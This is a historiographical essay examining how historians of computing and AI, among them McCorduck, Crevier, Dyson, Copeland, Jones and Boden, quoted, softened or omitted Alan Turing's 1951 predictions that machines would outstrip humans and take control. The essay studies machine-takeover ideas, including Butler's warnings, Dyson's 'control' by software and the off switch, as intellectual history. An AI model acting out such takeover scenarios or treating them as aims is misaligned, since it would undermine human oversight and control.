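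In the third opinion, machines manage the planet, which means they have taken control of it. McCorduck presents this as the happy alternative to replacement, but it is close to what Turing told the '51 Society to expect. He said only that the machines would be in charge, not that they would kill anyone or drive us out. Whether people would be relieved of a burden or lose their position depends on what the machines do with their power and whether people could ever take it back. Neither writer discusses this.

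The only person McCorduck names as worried is Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had published an article calling for a halt to artificial intelligence and some other kinds of research. She adds that he is "far from the first", without saying who came before him. Turing would not fit, because he predicted that machines would take control but never proposed a halt. A much better predecessor for Joy would be the scholar in *Erewhon* who wants to stop the machines while people still can.

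Asked whether she is worried, McCorduck agrees that the dangerous scenarios are "entirely plausible" but thinks the risk is worth taking because the benefits could be tremendous. Her examples are modest compared with the danger: robots that help old people stay in their own homes a little longer, tiny sensors that watched for terrorists at the Super Bowl, a machine to distinguish a natural outbreak of disease from an attack, and software that looks for cheating by securities traders. None of them needs a machine more intelligent than a person, so a sceptic could reply that we might have them all and still decline to build the kind of machine that could replace us.

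McCorduck says the risks of intelligent machines are scary and real, but that we should not say no to them. In the book, she says, she goes further and argues that we cannot. In her view, these machines continue a very old effort to collect and share knowledge, from libraries and encyclopedias to the World Wide Web, and people are not going to give that up. This is a reason to expect the work to continue, but it does not show that continuing is safe or that people could not stop before building machines that outstrip them.

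She is also cautious about predicting when such machines will arrive, describing herself as an optimist on the whole but less certain about the time scale than the inventor Ray Kurzweil. She points out that the best entry in a March 2004 desert race for driverless vehicles stopped after little more than seven miles.

McCorduck does not mention Turing in these answers, so the absence of his prediction is not an omission in the way it would be in a history's chapter on him. A historian can take the idea of machine takeover seriously without crediting Turing with it, or write about Turing at length without taking the idea seriously. A search of *Machines Who Think* for passages about machines replacing people would show that McCorduck had thought about the matter, but not whether she knew that Turing had.

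Much later, McCorduck still attributed the fear to the public at large. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, McCorduck (2015) recalls more than fifty years of shifting opinion about artificial intelligence, including the views that it is impossible, that it is negligible, that it is a joke and that it "will destroy the human race". She says that these extremes had lately given way to a recognition of the subject's importance.

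### Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes

McCorduck's best-known idea about the fear of thinking machines is that it is one side of a very old disagreement. She calls one side Hellenic, after the Greeks, who generally welcomed the idea of such machines. In Homer's *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus makes golden tripods that serve at banquets, as well as robots in human form. She calls the other side Hebraic, after the Second Commandment, which forbids making graven images. People on this side find the idea of a thinking machine wicked, even blasphemous. She thinks both attitudes are still strong.

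LaChat uses these labels in his article and gives Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt against their masters, as Hebraic examples. He quotes McCorduck's remark that *Frankenstein* contains nearly all the psychological, moral and social elements of the history of artificial intelligence. He believes that most lay people are on the Hebraic side and that their amusement at the new research hides a good deal of disquiet, perhaps a fear that our own creation will eclipse us. He discusses Turing a page or two later, but only for the test, which LaChat proposes as a way to decide whether a machine has become a person. LaChat was not writing a history and had no duty to report everything Turing said, but he had learned about both subjects from McCorduck's book and did not connect Turing with the fear of being eclipsed.

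Turing must count as a Hellene in McCorduck's scheme, because he wanted to build thinking machines and had no patience with the religious case against them. The first of the nine objections in his 1950 paper is the theological one, that God has given souls to men and women but not to machines. Turing replies that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. He cheerfully accepted the charge of heresy by putting the word "heretical" in the title of his 1951 talk.

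Yet Turing ends the same talk with the machines in control, which sounds like what a Hebraist would fear. McCorduck's two attitudes each combine a judgment about whether making thinking machines is wrong with a feeling about how things would turn out. The Hellene is at ease about both, and the Hebraist about neither. Turing fits neither attitude, because he saw nothing impious in making the machines but thought they would probably end up in charge of us. A reader who has classed him as a Hellene because of the 1950 paper will not think to look for a warning from him.

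McCorduck does not fit her own scheme much better. She too finds nothing wicked in the project, thinks the dangerous outcomes are entirely plausible, and wants the work to continue. Turing took nearly the same position on the radio half a century earlier, and she could have quoted him in support.

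## Two popular histories of the 1990s: Daniel Crevier and George Dyson

Two later histories for general readers use Turing quite differently. Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993) is about the people who tried to build thinking machines, while George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) explores the possibility that such machines are evolving without anyone designing them. Dyson took his title from an 1863 newspaper article by Samuel Butler, who later expanded it into the machine chapters of *Erewhon*. Turing names Butler in the same sentence of his Heretical Theory talk where he says we should expect machines to take control, so Dyson had a better reason than most historians to quote the talk.

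### Crevier on the search for artificial intelligence

Crevier knew the field firsthand. He received his doctorate in 1974 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Weizenbaum taught. The encyclopedia article *Daniel Crevier* says he founded Coreco, an image-processing company, in 1979, and lists reviews of his book in *Nature* and *Science*. Publishers Weekly's review of *AI* says he was an engineering professor at the University of Quebec.

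The library catalogue's summary of Crevier's book begins in the summer of 1956, when ten young scientists met to consider whether a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They expected to see it done in their lifetimes, but the results, according to the summary, were mixed.

A historian who starts there will naturally ask why such confident people achieved so much less than they had promised. Turing's forecast about typed answers, which in 1993 had only seven years left to run, would suit that question well, but his prediction that machines would take control does not. No research programme had ever promised that machines would take control, so nobody could fault the field when it didn't happen.

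Crevier's sources were also much like McCorduck's. Publishers Weekly describes the book as a social history covering more than thirty years, and names Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, among the people he cites. Such people had no more reason to mention Turing's warning to Crevier than they had to McCorduck in the 1970s.

This shows the book's emphasis, but not how many pages Crevier gives to Turing, which of Turing's texts he uses, or whether he mentions a takeover passage. A history that begins in 1956 can still discuss earlier work. Crevier's treatment of the takeover passages remains an open question, because only a search of the book's 386 pages could show that he left them out.

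The most important place to search is Crevier's closing discussion of the future of machine intelligence. He forecast that by 2020 or so computers would reason with common sense, which no thinking machine had yet managed. The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought this had "commanding implications" and said that Crevier set them aside to concentrate on the social history. But the review is very short, and its remark about the book's focus is not a reliable guide to the last few pages.

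If Crevier does describe a future in which machines rule people, it matters whom he cites for it. His forecast gave him more reason than Turing had to think about the subject, because Turing had allowed as much as a thousand years for the danger to arrive, while many of Crevier's readers could expect to be alive in 2020. But Crevier did not need Turing as an authority, because there were newer ones, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had published *Mind Children* in 1988. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), by Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, lists that book among the works that raised interest in a "technological singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence.

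Crevier could have discussed rule by machines at length, credited the idea to Moravec or a novelist, and still left Turing out. Hodges did something similar on his web page about the Turing test, where he credited the conclusion to transhumanists. If Crevier did this too, we would learn more than from a bare omission, because we could rule out that he thought the idea too silly for a serious history. The simpler explanation would then be that he did not know the idea was Turing's.

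### Dyson's question and his version of Turing

Dyson had no career in artificial intelligence to defend. He grew up at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, was a colleague of von Neumann. Parts of some of the earliest computers were rusting in nearby barns. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997), a review with an interview, reports that he took the interviewer's call in his kayak repair workshop in Washington state. He described the book as "a catalog of beginnings".

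The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines* (2001), calls Dyson's book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". Dyson argues that all intelligence is collective. A brain is a collection of neurons, none of which is intelligent, and Dyson thinks a global intelligence is now emerging in the same way from the connections among people and their machines. Suber finds the history rich but the argument too thin. Dyson makes the argument mostly in brief, sometimes oracular reflections at the ends of chapters, so those pages are a good place to look for anything he says about machines being in charge.

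In his review of *Darwin Among the Machines* (1998), Tal Cohen noted that Dyson hardly mentions Turing's test, the imitation game, although Turing is an important figure in the book. Suber likewise found that Dyson pays no attention to the usual picture of a single artificial mind that might pass it. So if Dyson does leave out Turing's passages about machines taking control, the fame of the imitation game, which opens the 1950 paper, cannot be the reason.

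Dyson presents Turing as a theorist of collective intelligence. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Dyson says people are wrong to think Turing expected any single step-by-step program to capture human intelligence. He writes that Turing knew how many connected neurons it took to make a brain, and how many brains it took to make a society in which language and intelligence could develop.

This is a fair reading of at least the 1948 report, where Turing says that a man in isolation does not develop any intellectual power and treats the search for new ideas as the work of the whole human community. The 1950 paper would also have suited Dyson, since Turing compares the education of a learning machine with evolution and hopes that an experimenter will get results faster than natural selection does.

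Dyson also describes Turing in Manchester, reading numbers directly off the screen of a Williams tube, a cathode-ray tube that stored data as spots of charge. Turing was working with that equipment around the time he told the '51 Society what he expected machines to do.

### Who predicts control in Dyson's excerpts

In July 1997 Dyson published long excerpts from the book on the website Edge. They are about Nils Barricelli, a mathematician who came to the Institute for Advanced Study in 1953 to test theories of evolution on its new computer. The text of the excerpts mentions Turing once, when Dyson writes that Barricelli blurred the distinction between living and non-living things as Turing had blurred the distinction between intelligence and non-intelligence with his universal machine.

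Barricelli divided part of the computer's memory into 512 cells and filled them with numbers he chose by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. Simple rules determined where each number would copy itself in the next generation, and a number could reproduce only when different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that reproduced together and repaired damage to themselves. Parasites overran them until he changed the rules. In later experiments he bred numbers that played a simple board game. They did not play as well as a human beginner until 1963, on a computer at Manchester, and then only briefly.

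Dyson sees modern software as descended from these numbers. Programmers combined basic instructions into subroutines, and subroutines into languages and operating systems, which spread between machines by floppy disk and then over the Internet. He writes that, with our help, self-reproducing numbers now exercise "increasingly detailed and far-reaching control over the conditions in our universe". He then asks whether the predictions of Samuel Butler and Nils Barricelli are coming true.

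Dyson raises the subject of control as an old prediction that may be coming true, and he credits the prediction to Butler and Barricelli. Turing, who had read Butler and explicitly drawn the conclusion about computers, appears a few pages earlier as the inventor of the universal machine. Hodges divided the credit in much the same way on his web page.

The excerpts do not show that Dyson omitted the takeover passages. They cover one topic in a 286-page book, and he could easily quote the Heretical Theory talk in a chapter on Turing or on Butler.

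Dyson's "control" is also weaker than Turing's. To the objection that people design and copy software, while living things reproduce by themselves, he replies that the proper counterpart of software is a molecule of DNA, which also needs a host to copy it. This reasonably defends the comparison with life, but it does not show that software is in charge. People spread code because it is useful to them, so software controls people only in the sense that wheat controls farmers. Turing's machines would take control in the ordinary sense, because they had become cleverer than we are.

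### What the Heretical Theory talk offered Dyson

The last paragraph of Turing's talk is close to the ideas in Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines*. Dyson believed that intelligence comes from communication among many parts, and Turing expected machines to converse with one another to sharpen their wits. In the publisher's description of the book, digital creatures will soon surpass humans in speed, intelligence and longevity. Turing also expected machines to outstrip us quickly and not to die.

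Dyson comes closest to Turing on whether we would understand the machines at all. Turing expected intellectuals to be kept busy working out what the machines meant. Dyson makes the same point with the brass head, a talking machine of medieval legend. In a passage that Cohen quotes, he writes that the head, once it talks, may not use "a language that we can understand". He adds that our intelligence may end up in a subsidiary role or be left behind.

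The talk would also have strengthened Dyson's account of Butler's influence. According to a review from *IEEE Micro*, reposted on the Interesting People mailing list, the book traces a line from the ideas of Hobbes and Butler through Gödel, Turing and von Neumann to digital computing. The publisher's description says that Butler and other early thinkers "rehearsed the discoveries" of Turing's generation, which requires only that Butler came first and said something similar. Turing's reference to *Erewhon* shows that he had read Butler and agreed with part of what he wrote.

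But Dyson may have had less use for Butler's warning than his title suggests. *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), a review in Times Higher Education, says that he builds his story around the unresolved debate between Butler and Darwin. That debate was about whether some kind of intelligence guides biological evolution or whether chance and selection are enough. In the excerpts on Edge, Dyson draws on Butler's later books on evolution and presents Barricelli as reviving Butler's case for an intelligence at the level of the species. Turing had no part in this dispute and referred to Butler only for the idea of machines in control.

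Dyson also disagreed with the warning. According to Salon's summary of his position, Butler misses the point when he complains that people are becoming slaves to machines, because we could be their partners instead. Dyson told the interviewer that the Net would immediately stop working without the people at their desks. Suber took the book to mean that machine intelligence will be more an extension or a society of human intelligence than a rival to it.

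Turing's prediction assumes that people and machines are rivals. If they are becoming parts of one organism, it makes little sense to ask which has taken control, just as it makes little sense to ask which half of a brain has. A historian with that view might read the last paragraph of the talk and conclude that Turing, like Butler, had asked the wrong question. That would hardly justify leaving Turing out, since the historian could argue with him in print.

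Partnership does not remove Turing's worry as easily as this suggests. The more people and machines depend on each other, the more people lose by using the off switch that Turing mentioned in the May 1951 broadcast. Dyson says the machines would need people too, but animals also needed the single-celled organisms that joined together to form them. Dyson told Salon that for those organisms it had been "the end of freedom", and that "we're at that stage now". He thought that whether this was good or bad depended entirely on how you looked at it.

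He was more worried that people would become stupid. He argued that evolution gets rid of whatever an organism no longer needs, and that this could come to include human intelligence. Turing had expected something closer to the opposite, at least for intellectuals, who would have to work hard to keep up with the machines.

### What a search of Dyson's book could settle

Dyson's book would be fairly easy to check, since the references in the Addison-Wesley edition of *Darwin among the machines* run from page 229 to page 261 and an index follows. An entry for Sara Turing's memoir would show that Dyson had access to the Heretical Theory talk. An entry for *Philosophia Mathematica*, which printed the talk in 1996, is less likely because he was still writing when that issue came out. He looks back on Barricelli's experiments, which began in 1953, "after forty-three years".

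The index would also show how Dyson treats I. J. Good, the statistician who worked with Turing on German codes and in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better ones. Good is the obvious link between Turing's prediction and later ideas about runaway machine intelligence. He is not among the twenty figures Suber names in describing the book's history, but Suber was giving examples. It remains unclear whether Dyson quotes Turing's talk, and whether or how he connects Butler, Turing and Good.

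The only evidence of what Dyson remembered from Turing at such a moment comes from eight years later, in an essay that Boing Boing (2005) excerpted. On a visit to Google, one of his hosts told him that the company was scanning books not for people to read but "to be read by an AI." Driving away, Dyson recalled that Turing had answered the theological objection in his 1950 paper by saying that the builders of thinking machines would only be providing mansions for the souls that God creates.

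The line about souls that Dyson chose in 2005 is beautiful and soothing, but Turing himself went on to call it mere speculation and said that theological arguments did not impress him much. *The Essential Turing*, published a year before Dyson made his choice, contained both that line and the sentence about machines taking control. We cannot tell from his choice what he had read by 1997, but it suggests that the 1950 paper was the work he most associated with Turing, even though he had written a history that largely ignored its most famous idea.

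### Comparing the two

The omission of Turing's sentence about Butler would be much more significant in Dyson's book than in Crevier's. Crevier was following a research programme that began after Turing's death, and his subject did not lead him to the Heretical Theory talk. Dyson went looking for forgotten people who had thought about the evolution of machines, and found some whom hardly any other historian of computing mentions. He also quotes so much that, as Cohen remarks, the book can at times look like nothing but a very good piece of library research. He would surely have used Turing's sentence if he had come across it, so its absence would be fairly good evidence that he had not.

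Taylor and Dorin also begin with Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines", and they identify takeover by intelligent machines as the most prominent theme in the writings they survey. They discuss fiction by Philip K. Dick from 1953 and 1955 but do not mention Turing's talks of 1951. The omission is understandable because their subject was machines that reproduce and evolve, while Turing's machines learn from a teacher. Dyson did not have this excuse, since he made Turing part of his story.

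Quoting the passage would be more damaging to other historians if Crevier did it than if Dyson did. A quotation in Dyson would show that a determined researcher with a special interest in Butler could find the passage before 1999. Crevier had no such interest to guide him and could have found the talk in print only in Sara Turing's memoir.

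## The scholarly editions: Jack Copeland and Allan Jones

It is hard to tell what Crevier and Dyson had read, but Jack Copeland and Allan Jones certainly had access to the takeover passages, so lack of access cannot explain how they treated them. Copeland edited both of Turing's 1951 talks for publication. Jones, a lecturer at the Open University, used the BBC's transcripts to write an article about the five-part series that included the May 1951 broadcast. Copeland's *The Essential Turing* and Jones's article both came out in 2004.

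### Copeland's introduction to the Heretical Theory talk

Copeland's introduction in *The Essential Turing* (pages 465–471) is longer than the four-page talk it introduces. He starts with the '51 Society, then explains how Turing thought a machine could learn and why Turing wanted to give each machine a supply of random digits. The longest part, about three pages, covers what Turing called the mathematical objection.

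The objection starts from Gödel's theorem and a related result of Turing's. In 1936 Turing proved that none of his abstract machines can correctly determine, for every such machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. Each will get some cases wrong or never answer them. Human mathematicians, however, seem able to keep finding more powerful methods. The philosopher John Lucas concluded in a 1961 article that minds cannot be machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose has defended a version of the same argument. Copeland points out that the argument, if sound, would rule out many other kinds of machine besides Turing's, so it is hard to see what scientific account of the mind Lucas or Penrose could still accept.

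Turing replied that the theorem applies only to machines that never make mistakes. Mathematicians do make them, and he thought this was unavoidable if they were sometimes to find an entirely new method. Copeland tentatively suggests that Turing's full answer was learning. A teacher can give the machine a better method when it goes wrong, or the machine can search for one itself. Each time it learns a method, it becomes, in effect, a different machine that can prove more than the old one.

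This is a useful guide to a difficult argument, but Copeland does not mention the argument's connection to the end of the talk, which he treats separately under the heading "The Future". If the mathematical objection were sound, people would always be able to do something that machines could not, which could reassure anyone worried about being outstripped. By answering the objection, Turing removed one reason to think that machines would stop short of us.

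### Copeland's paragraph on the future

"The Future" is one paragraph of four sentences. In the first, Copeland says that Turing ends with "a vision of the future, now hackneyed", in which intelligent computers outstrip our powers and take control. In the second, he says there is "more of the same" in the May 1951 broadcast, and in the third he writes, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff."

The fourth sentence of Copeland's paragraph begins with "Nevertheless" and is about as long as the other three together. In it he says that these images show Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were minuscule and people had programmed them to do only the most straightforward tasks. Gonçalves criticises the paragraph but stops quoting it just before this sentence, which makes Copeland sound more dismissive than he was.

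Turing deserves the praise. He estimated in the broadcast that imitating a brain would probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester. To foresee from that machine that people would be overtaken, he had to understand that the obstacles were storage and programming, and that no new kind of machine was needed. Copeland may be too generous in writing "now", which implies that the idea was still fresh in 1951. Turing had taken it from Butler's 1872 novel, and robots had been rebelling on stage since the 1920s. Copeland's introduction does not mention Butler.

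But Copeland is praising Turing's understanding of computers, and he never asks whether the prediction was right. He quotes "outstrip our feeble powers" and "take control", but leaves out what Turing wrote between them, that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He also leaves out the "therefore", so the reader gets two images with no argument joining them and has no premise to accept or dispute. Becoming hackneyed doesn't count against a prediction either, since there may be something in an idea that people repeat so often.

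By the definitions used here, Copeland both quotes and softens Turing's prediction. He prints the passage in full, which most historians did not do, but he first tells readers that it is comic-strip stuff.

Copeland could also have asked I. J. Good about it, since he thanks Good in the acknowledgements. Good's 1965 article on the ultraintelligent machine would have been an obvious citation under "The Future", but Copeland does not cite it. The seven works he recommends for further reading are mostly about Gödel's theorem and the mind. One of them is his own, so the balance of the introduction probably reflects what he was working on.

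### Copeland on the May 1951 broadcast

Copeland's introduction to the broadcast (pages 476–481) has even less on the subject. He discusses whether a machine that imitates a brain can be said to think, and spends about two pages on free will, where he reports Max Newman's recollection that Turing was convinced the brain had a "roulette wheel" in it somewhere. He then discusses Turing's claim that a digital computer with enough speed and storage can do the work of any other calculating machine. He distinguishes this claim from the Church–Turing thesis, which is about what a human clerk could work out by following rules with pencil and paper.

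At the end, under "Other Notable Features", Copeland picks out two more things. One is Turing's discussion of Ada Lovelace, the Victorian mathematician who wrote that a computing machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. The other is an analogy Copeland calls "glorious", in which programming a computer to behave like a brain is like writing a treatise on family life on Mars without enough paper. He does not mention the takeover passage here or anywhere else in the introduction, which is odd given that Turing warns in it that our own species might be superseded.

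This introduction would be an omission without the earlier remark about "more of the same." That remark is misleading, though, because Turing predicts machine control only in the Heretical Theory talk, and mentions the off switch and the thousand-year limit only in the broadcast.

Copeland's introduction to the next text, the BBC discussion of January 1952, has a section called "Turing's Predictions" (pages 489–490). In it, he corrects writers who had reversed Turing's 1950 forecast by claiming he said computers would fool the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. He then takes Turing's remark in the discussion that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand any chance "with no questions barred", and restates it as a forecast for 2052 or later. Both forecasts are about the imitation game. Copeland does not include the prediction that machines would take control, which appears 14 pages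 earlier in the same book, or the warning about the next millennium, which appears three pages earlier.

Copeland's earlier edition of the talks, *A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing*, seems to have had much the same emphasis. The computer science bibliography dblp dates it 1995, but Copeland and Jones both give 1999. Jones says that Copeland's commentary on the May 1951 broadcast was mostly about how to interpret the phrase "any machine", with a few paragraphs on free will. Jones's page numbers leave only about two pages, 446–448, for any introduction to the Heretical Theory talk. It is unclear whether Copeland already called that talk's ending hackneyed in 1999, but those pages should show it if he did.

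Copeland could reasonably give the ending of the Heretical Theory talk a single paragraph. An introduction should explain what readers would find difficult, and the mathematical objection is difficult, while anybody can follow the talk's last paragraph without help. He also prints both talks, so readers lose nothing that Turing said. But this doesn't justify spending half of that single paragraph telling readers not to take the ending seriously, when the only reason he gives is that they have heard it before.

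### Where Jones's quotations stop

Jones did not reprint the broadcast, so his readers depended much more on what he chose to quote. He wanted to make the five talks known, since all but Turing's had received little attention, and he summarised each with quotations and commentary. He thought they were most valuable as evidence of how the pioneers explained computers to the public. He says they give a sense of what the speakers thought significant, what a nonspecialist audience might understand, and "where developments might lead".

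He gives Turing about two pages (8–10) and follows the argument closely. He quotes Turing's opening sentence about mechanical brains, the claim that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine, and the forecast about typed answers at the end of the century. He also quotes Turing's views that a computer can originate something and that programming a machine to think should be rather like teaching.

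Jones then observes that Turing spoke more freely of machines "thinking" on the radio than he had in *Mind*, and gives three examples. The last is from the sentence in which Turing finishes discussing the rational arguments on both sides. Jones ends the quotation there with an ellipsis. In the script that Copeland printed, the sentence continues, "but something should also be said about the irrational arguments," and the takeover passage comes next.

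Jones's quotations run from the first sentence on page 482 of the printed script to the middle of a sentence on page 485, stopping one clause before the takeover passage. His readers therefore miss roughly the last of the script's five pages, including the closing paragraph, where Turing refuses to name anything that a machine could never imitate. Jones does not report the takeover passage anywhere in the article (*IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, volume 26, number 2, pages 3–15).

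Jones reports how each of the other four talks ended but omits the ending of Turing's, which is by far the most startling of the five. Hartree ended with chess, and Newman said that the end of his talk was no place for controversy. Freddie Williams, who had helped to invent the Manchester computer's memory, ended by saying that research continued. Maurice Wilkes, who had designed the Cambridge computer, expected exciting developments but noted that no machine had yet learned to play bridge.

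Jones says he did not have the space to discuss each broadcast in depth, which helps explain his selection. He was also comparing the talks, and found a common topic in Lovelace's remark, which Hartree accepted, Newman doubted and Turing rejected, at least as people usually understand it. None of the passages he reports from the other four speakers is about machines outstripping people, so Turing's ending would not have fitted the comparison.

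Jones also believed that Turing was repeating himself. He says that Hodges's biography discusses the broadcast in "a few sentences", which point out that Turing had already set out the same ideas elsewhere, mainly in *Mind*, and he comments, "This is true." It is true of nearly everything up to the point where Jones stops quoting, but not of the ending of the broadcast. If Hodges gave the broadcast only a few sentences, he had little room there for the takeover passage, though he could still have quoted one of the talks in another chapter.

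None of this quite excuses the omission. Jones wanted to show where the speakers thought their work might lead, and Turing said plainly that it might lead to machines more intelligent than we are. Jones also notes that the speakers kept reassuring listeners that they were not building "electronic brains", and that Turing was something of an exception. The best evidence that Turing was an exception is the ending Jones left out, where Turing says that speakers customarily offer comfort and that he cannot.

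The omission also leaves open whether Turing delivered the ending as he wrote it. *The Essential Turing* prints his own script, which could differ from what he said on air. The BBC's transcript shows what he said, because staff made it from the recording, which is now lost. Jones had that transcript and could have settled the question. The article's only confirmation that any of the passage was broadcast comes from a reviewer.

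### How listeners responded in 1951

Martin Armstrong reviewed the talk in *The Listener*, writing that every few minutes he wanted to put up his hand like a schoolboy and ask Mr Turing to explain what he meant. Jones sympathises, calling it the densest talk of the series. Armstrong then recalled Turing's remark that many people dislike the idea of a thinking machine, and had these people say, "If machines could think, where would we be?"

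The question recognisably comes from the takeover passage, where Turing's script reads "it might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" Armstrong drops the part about greater intelligence, so that people seem troubled merely because machines might think. He also gives the question to "they", though Turing had asked it in his own voice. This lets Armstrong brush the worry aside and turn to the word "think". He argues that to say a machine thinks is to define thought as a mechanical process. Armstrong, who had just heard the talk, was the first to soften Turing's warning, within nine days of the broadcast.

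The other response Jones found is a letter from Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow and a computer enthusiast. Strachey wrote to Turing just after hearing the talk. He called it "most stimulating" and suspected that many people would find it provocative. He said it fitted extraordinarily well with what he had been thinking. According to Jones, the rest of the four-page letter is about the idea that making a computer think would be like teaching. Strachey later became a leading theorist of programming and founded the Programming Research Group at Oxford.

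As a schoolmaster, Strachey would naturally take up the remark about teaching, so if his letter doesn't mention the danger, that tells us little. The letter can be checked at King's College, Cambridge. But it shows that a sympathetic and very able listener could hear the whole talk and respond at length to a single sentence from the middle of it.

Nobody knows exactly how many other people heard the warning, since Jones's figure of 90,000 is for a typical broadcast. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot puts Turing's audience at about 100,000, also based on BBC estimates. A 1949 survey classed 35 per cent of the Third Programme's audience as working class, although the BBC seems to have used the term more broadly than people do now.

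Archibald Clow, a BBC producer who met Turing in 1950, noticed a hesitation in his speech and doubted that he would be any good as a speaker. Clow also reported that Turing was not keen to talk along the lines of his paper in *Mind*, and suspected that a bad reception had made him "excessively cautious". Christopher Holme, who was more senior, overruled Clow. Proudfoot says the producer of the 1951 talk was pleased with how naturally Turing spoke.

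Any caution Turing had in 1950 was gone by May 1951. The ending of his talk was probably his own idea. Wilkes told Jones that T. S. Gregory, who produced the series, had not briefed him and had asked him only to change how he pronounced certain words. Gregory, a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic, was interested in philosophy and theology. He might well have enjoyed Turing's ending, but nothing suggests that he asked for it.

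### Jones's other articles

Jones's earlier *Pioneers on the air* (2002) surveys BBC talks on computers from 1946 to 1956, focusing mainly on how the speakers compared artificial with human intelligence. The ending of Turing's talk would have suited that theme well, and someone should check whether Jones used it.

Jones returned to the May 1951 broadcast in an article too late to count among the histories before 2010. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) again discusses Turing's argument about brains and machines and again leaves out the takeover passage. This time, a lack of interest in people's fears is unlikely to explain the omission, because Jones was looking for signs of them. He remarks that a 1946 talk gave no sign "as yet" of anxiety about the new machines. He also quotes the flippant opening of a 1956 talk by the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays, about a conference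 badge showing a goose-stepping robot, and connects it with memories of totalitarianism. Yet Turing had told his listeners in 1951 that the danger from machines was "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

Jones also writes that he knew of only one broadcaster who recognised that computers might raise social issues: Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who led the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener spoke on 30 April 1951, about two weeks before Turing. He predicted that computers would become cheap enough to replace individual workers, and warned that a few people could make quick fortunes while their former employees had no jobs.

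Jones may have meant "social" narrowly. Wiener discussed economics and who would own the machines, and Turing mentioned neither in May. Still, it would be strange to call unemployment a social issue but not the prospect of people losing their place as the most intelligent species. And if Copeland is right that the '51 Society was a BBC programme, Turing did talk about jobs on the air, in the Heretical Theory talk, a few sentences before he predicted that machines would take control.

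## Margaret Boden's Mind as Machine

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) could have read both of Turing's 1951 talks while finishing her history of cognitive science, *Mind as Machine* (2006), because Copeland's paperback edition came out in 2004. Cognitive science uses ideas from computing to study the mind. It draws on psychology, linguistics, philosophy, neuroscience, anthropology and artificial intelligence, and Boden covers them all in two volumes and seventeen chapters. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2008), in *Review of Margaret Boden, ‘Mind as Machine’*, put the length at around a million words, with over 4,000 references.

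Boden had taken part in much of what she describes. Gilbert Harman's review, which a subscriber reposted to a transhumanist mailing list, calls her a philosopher, psychologist and computer scientist who had been active in the field "pretty much from the start". She founded the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences at the University of Sussex and knew many of the people she wrote about. Müller quotes her first page, where she calls the book "a historical essay, not an encyclopedia".

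Jones had only thirteen pages to cover five broadcasts, so lack of space could excuse passing over the takeover passages. Boden hardly had that excuse, but she had a different reason to pass over them. Her subject is whether the human mind works like a machine, which is a separate question from what machines might one day do to people. Computers interest her mainly for what they reveal about people.

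Turing's May 1951 broadcast would still have suited Boden well. Its closing remark, that trying to build a thinking machine should teach us how we think, is close to a motto for cognitive science. The remark comes just after the passage about machines taking over, so if Boden quotes it, she almost certainly saw his warning too.

### Which of Turing's works Boden used

Boden gives Turing nearly thirty pages, spread over several chapters, and her topics show which of his works she needed. She discusses his abstract computer of 1936 (pages 169–177) and his 1952 mathematical theory of how embryos take shape (1261–1268). She also has a page on Turing and connectionism (886), the approach to artificial intelligence that uses networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. For that page she would have needed his 1948 report, which described such networks. Her discussion of thinking machines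 and the Turing test (1346–1356) is about the 1950 paper.

Boden could have written all of this without either of the 1951 talks. There is a weak hint that she had Copeland's edition. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, notes that two earlier writers had mentioned Robin Gandy's memory of Turing giggling over the 1950 paper: Copeland, on page 433 of *The Essential Turing*, and Boden, on page 1351. If Boden found the story in Copeland, the sentence about machines taking control was 42 pages away in the same book. But she may have taken the story from Gandy's own account, which had been in print since 1996.

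Boden's references (pages 1453–1586) would show whether she knew the 2004 edition. It probably didn't come out too late for her to use, since Müller thought she had read almost everything important, including forthcoming work. The name index, which starts on page 1613, would help show whether she discusses Turing's prediction. Samuel Butler would be the most useful entry, because Turing names him in the sentence about control and a historian of psychology has few other reasons to mention him.

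Boden had known the 1950 paper for much longer. She edited *The Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1990), one of the anthologies that reprinted it. Her choice is weak evidence of what she thought of the prediction, because in 1990 the Heretical Theory talk was in print only in Sara Turing's memoir, and an editor who wanted one piece by Turing would have chosen the paper from *Mind* anyway. Still, it means she had settled on the paper as the text to read well before the talks were easy to find. Someone who had done so might look up the talks in a new edition only to clear up a detail in the paper.

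### Boden's reading of the 1950 paper

Boden's main discussion of the paper is in her chapter on the philosophy of mind, under the heading "Turing Throws Down the Gauntlet" (1346). Its three parts are "Sketch of a future AI" (1346), "The gauntlet spurned" (1349) and "The Turing Test: Then and now" (1351). These headings present the paper as a challenge to philosophers, which they apparently declined. Boden puts the plan for research before the test, although Turing starts with the imitation game and leaves the plan until last.

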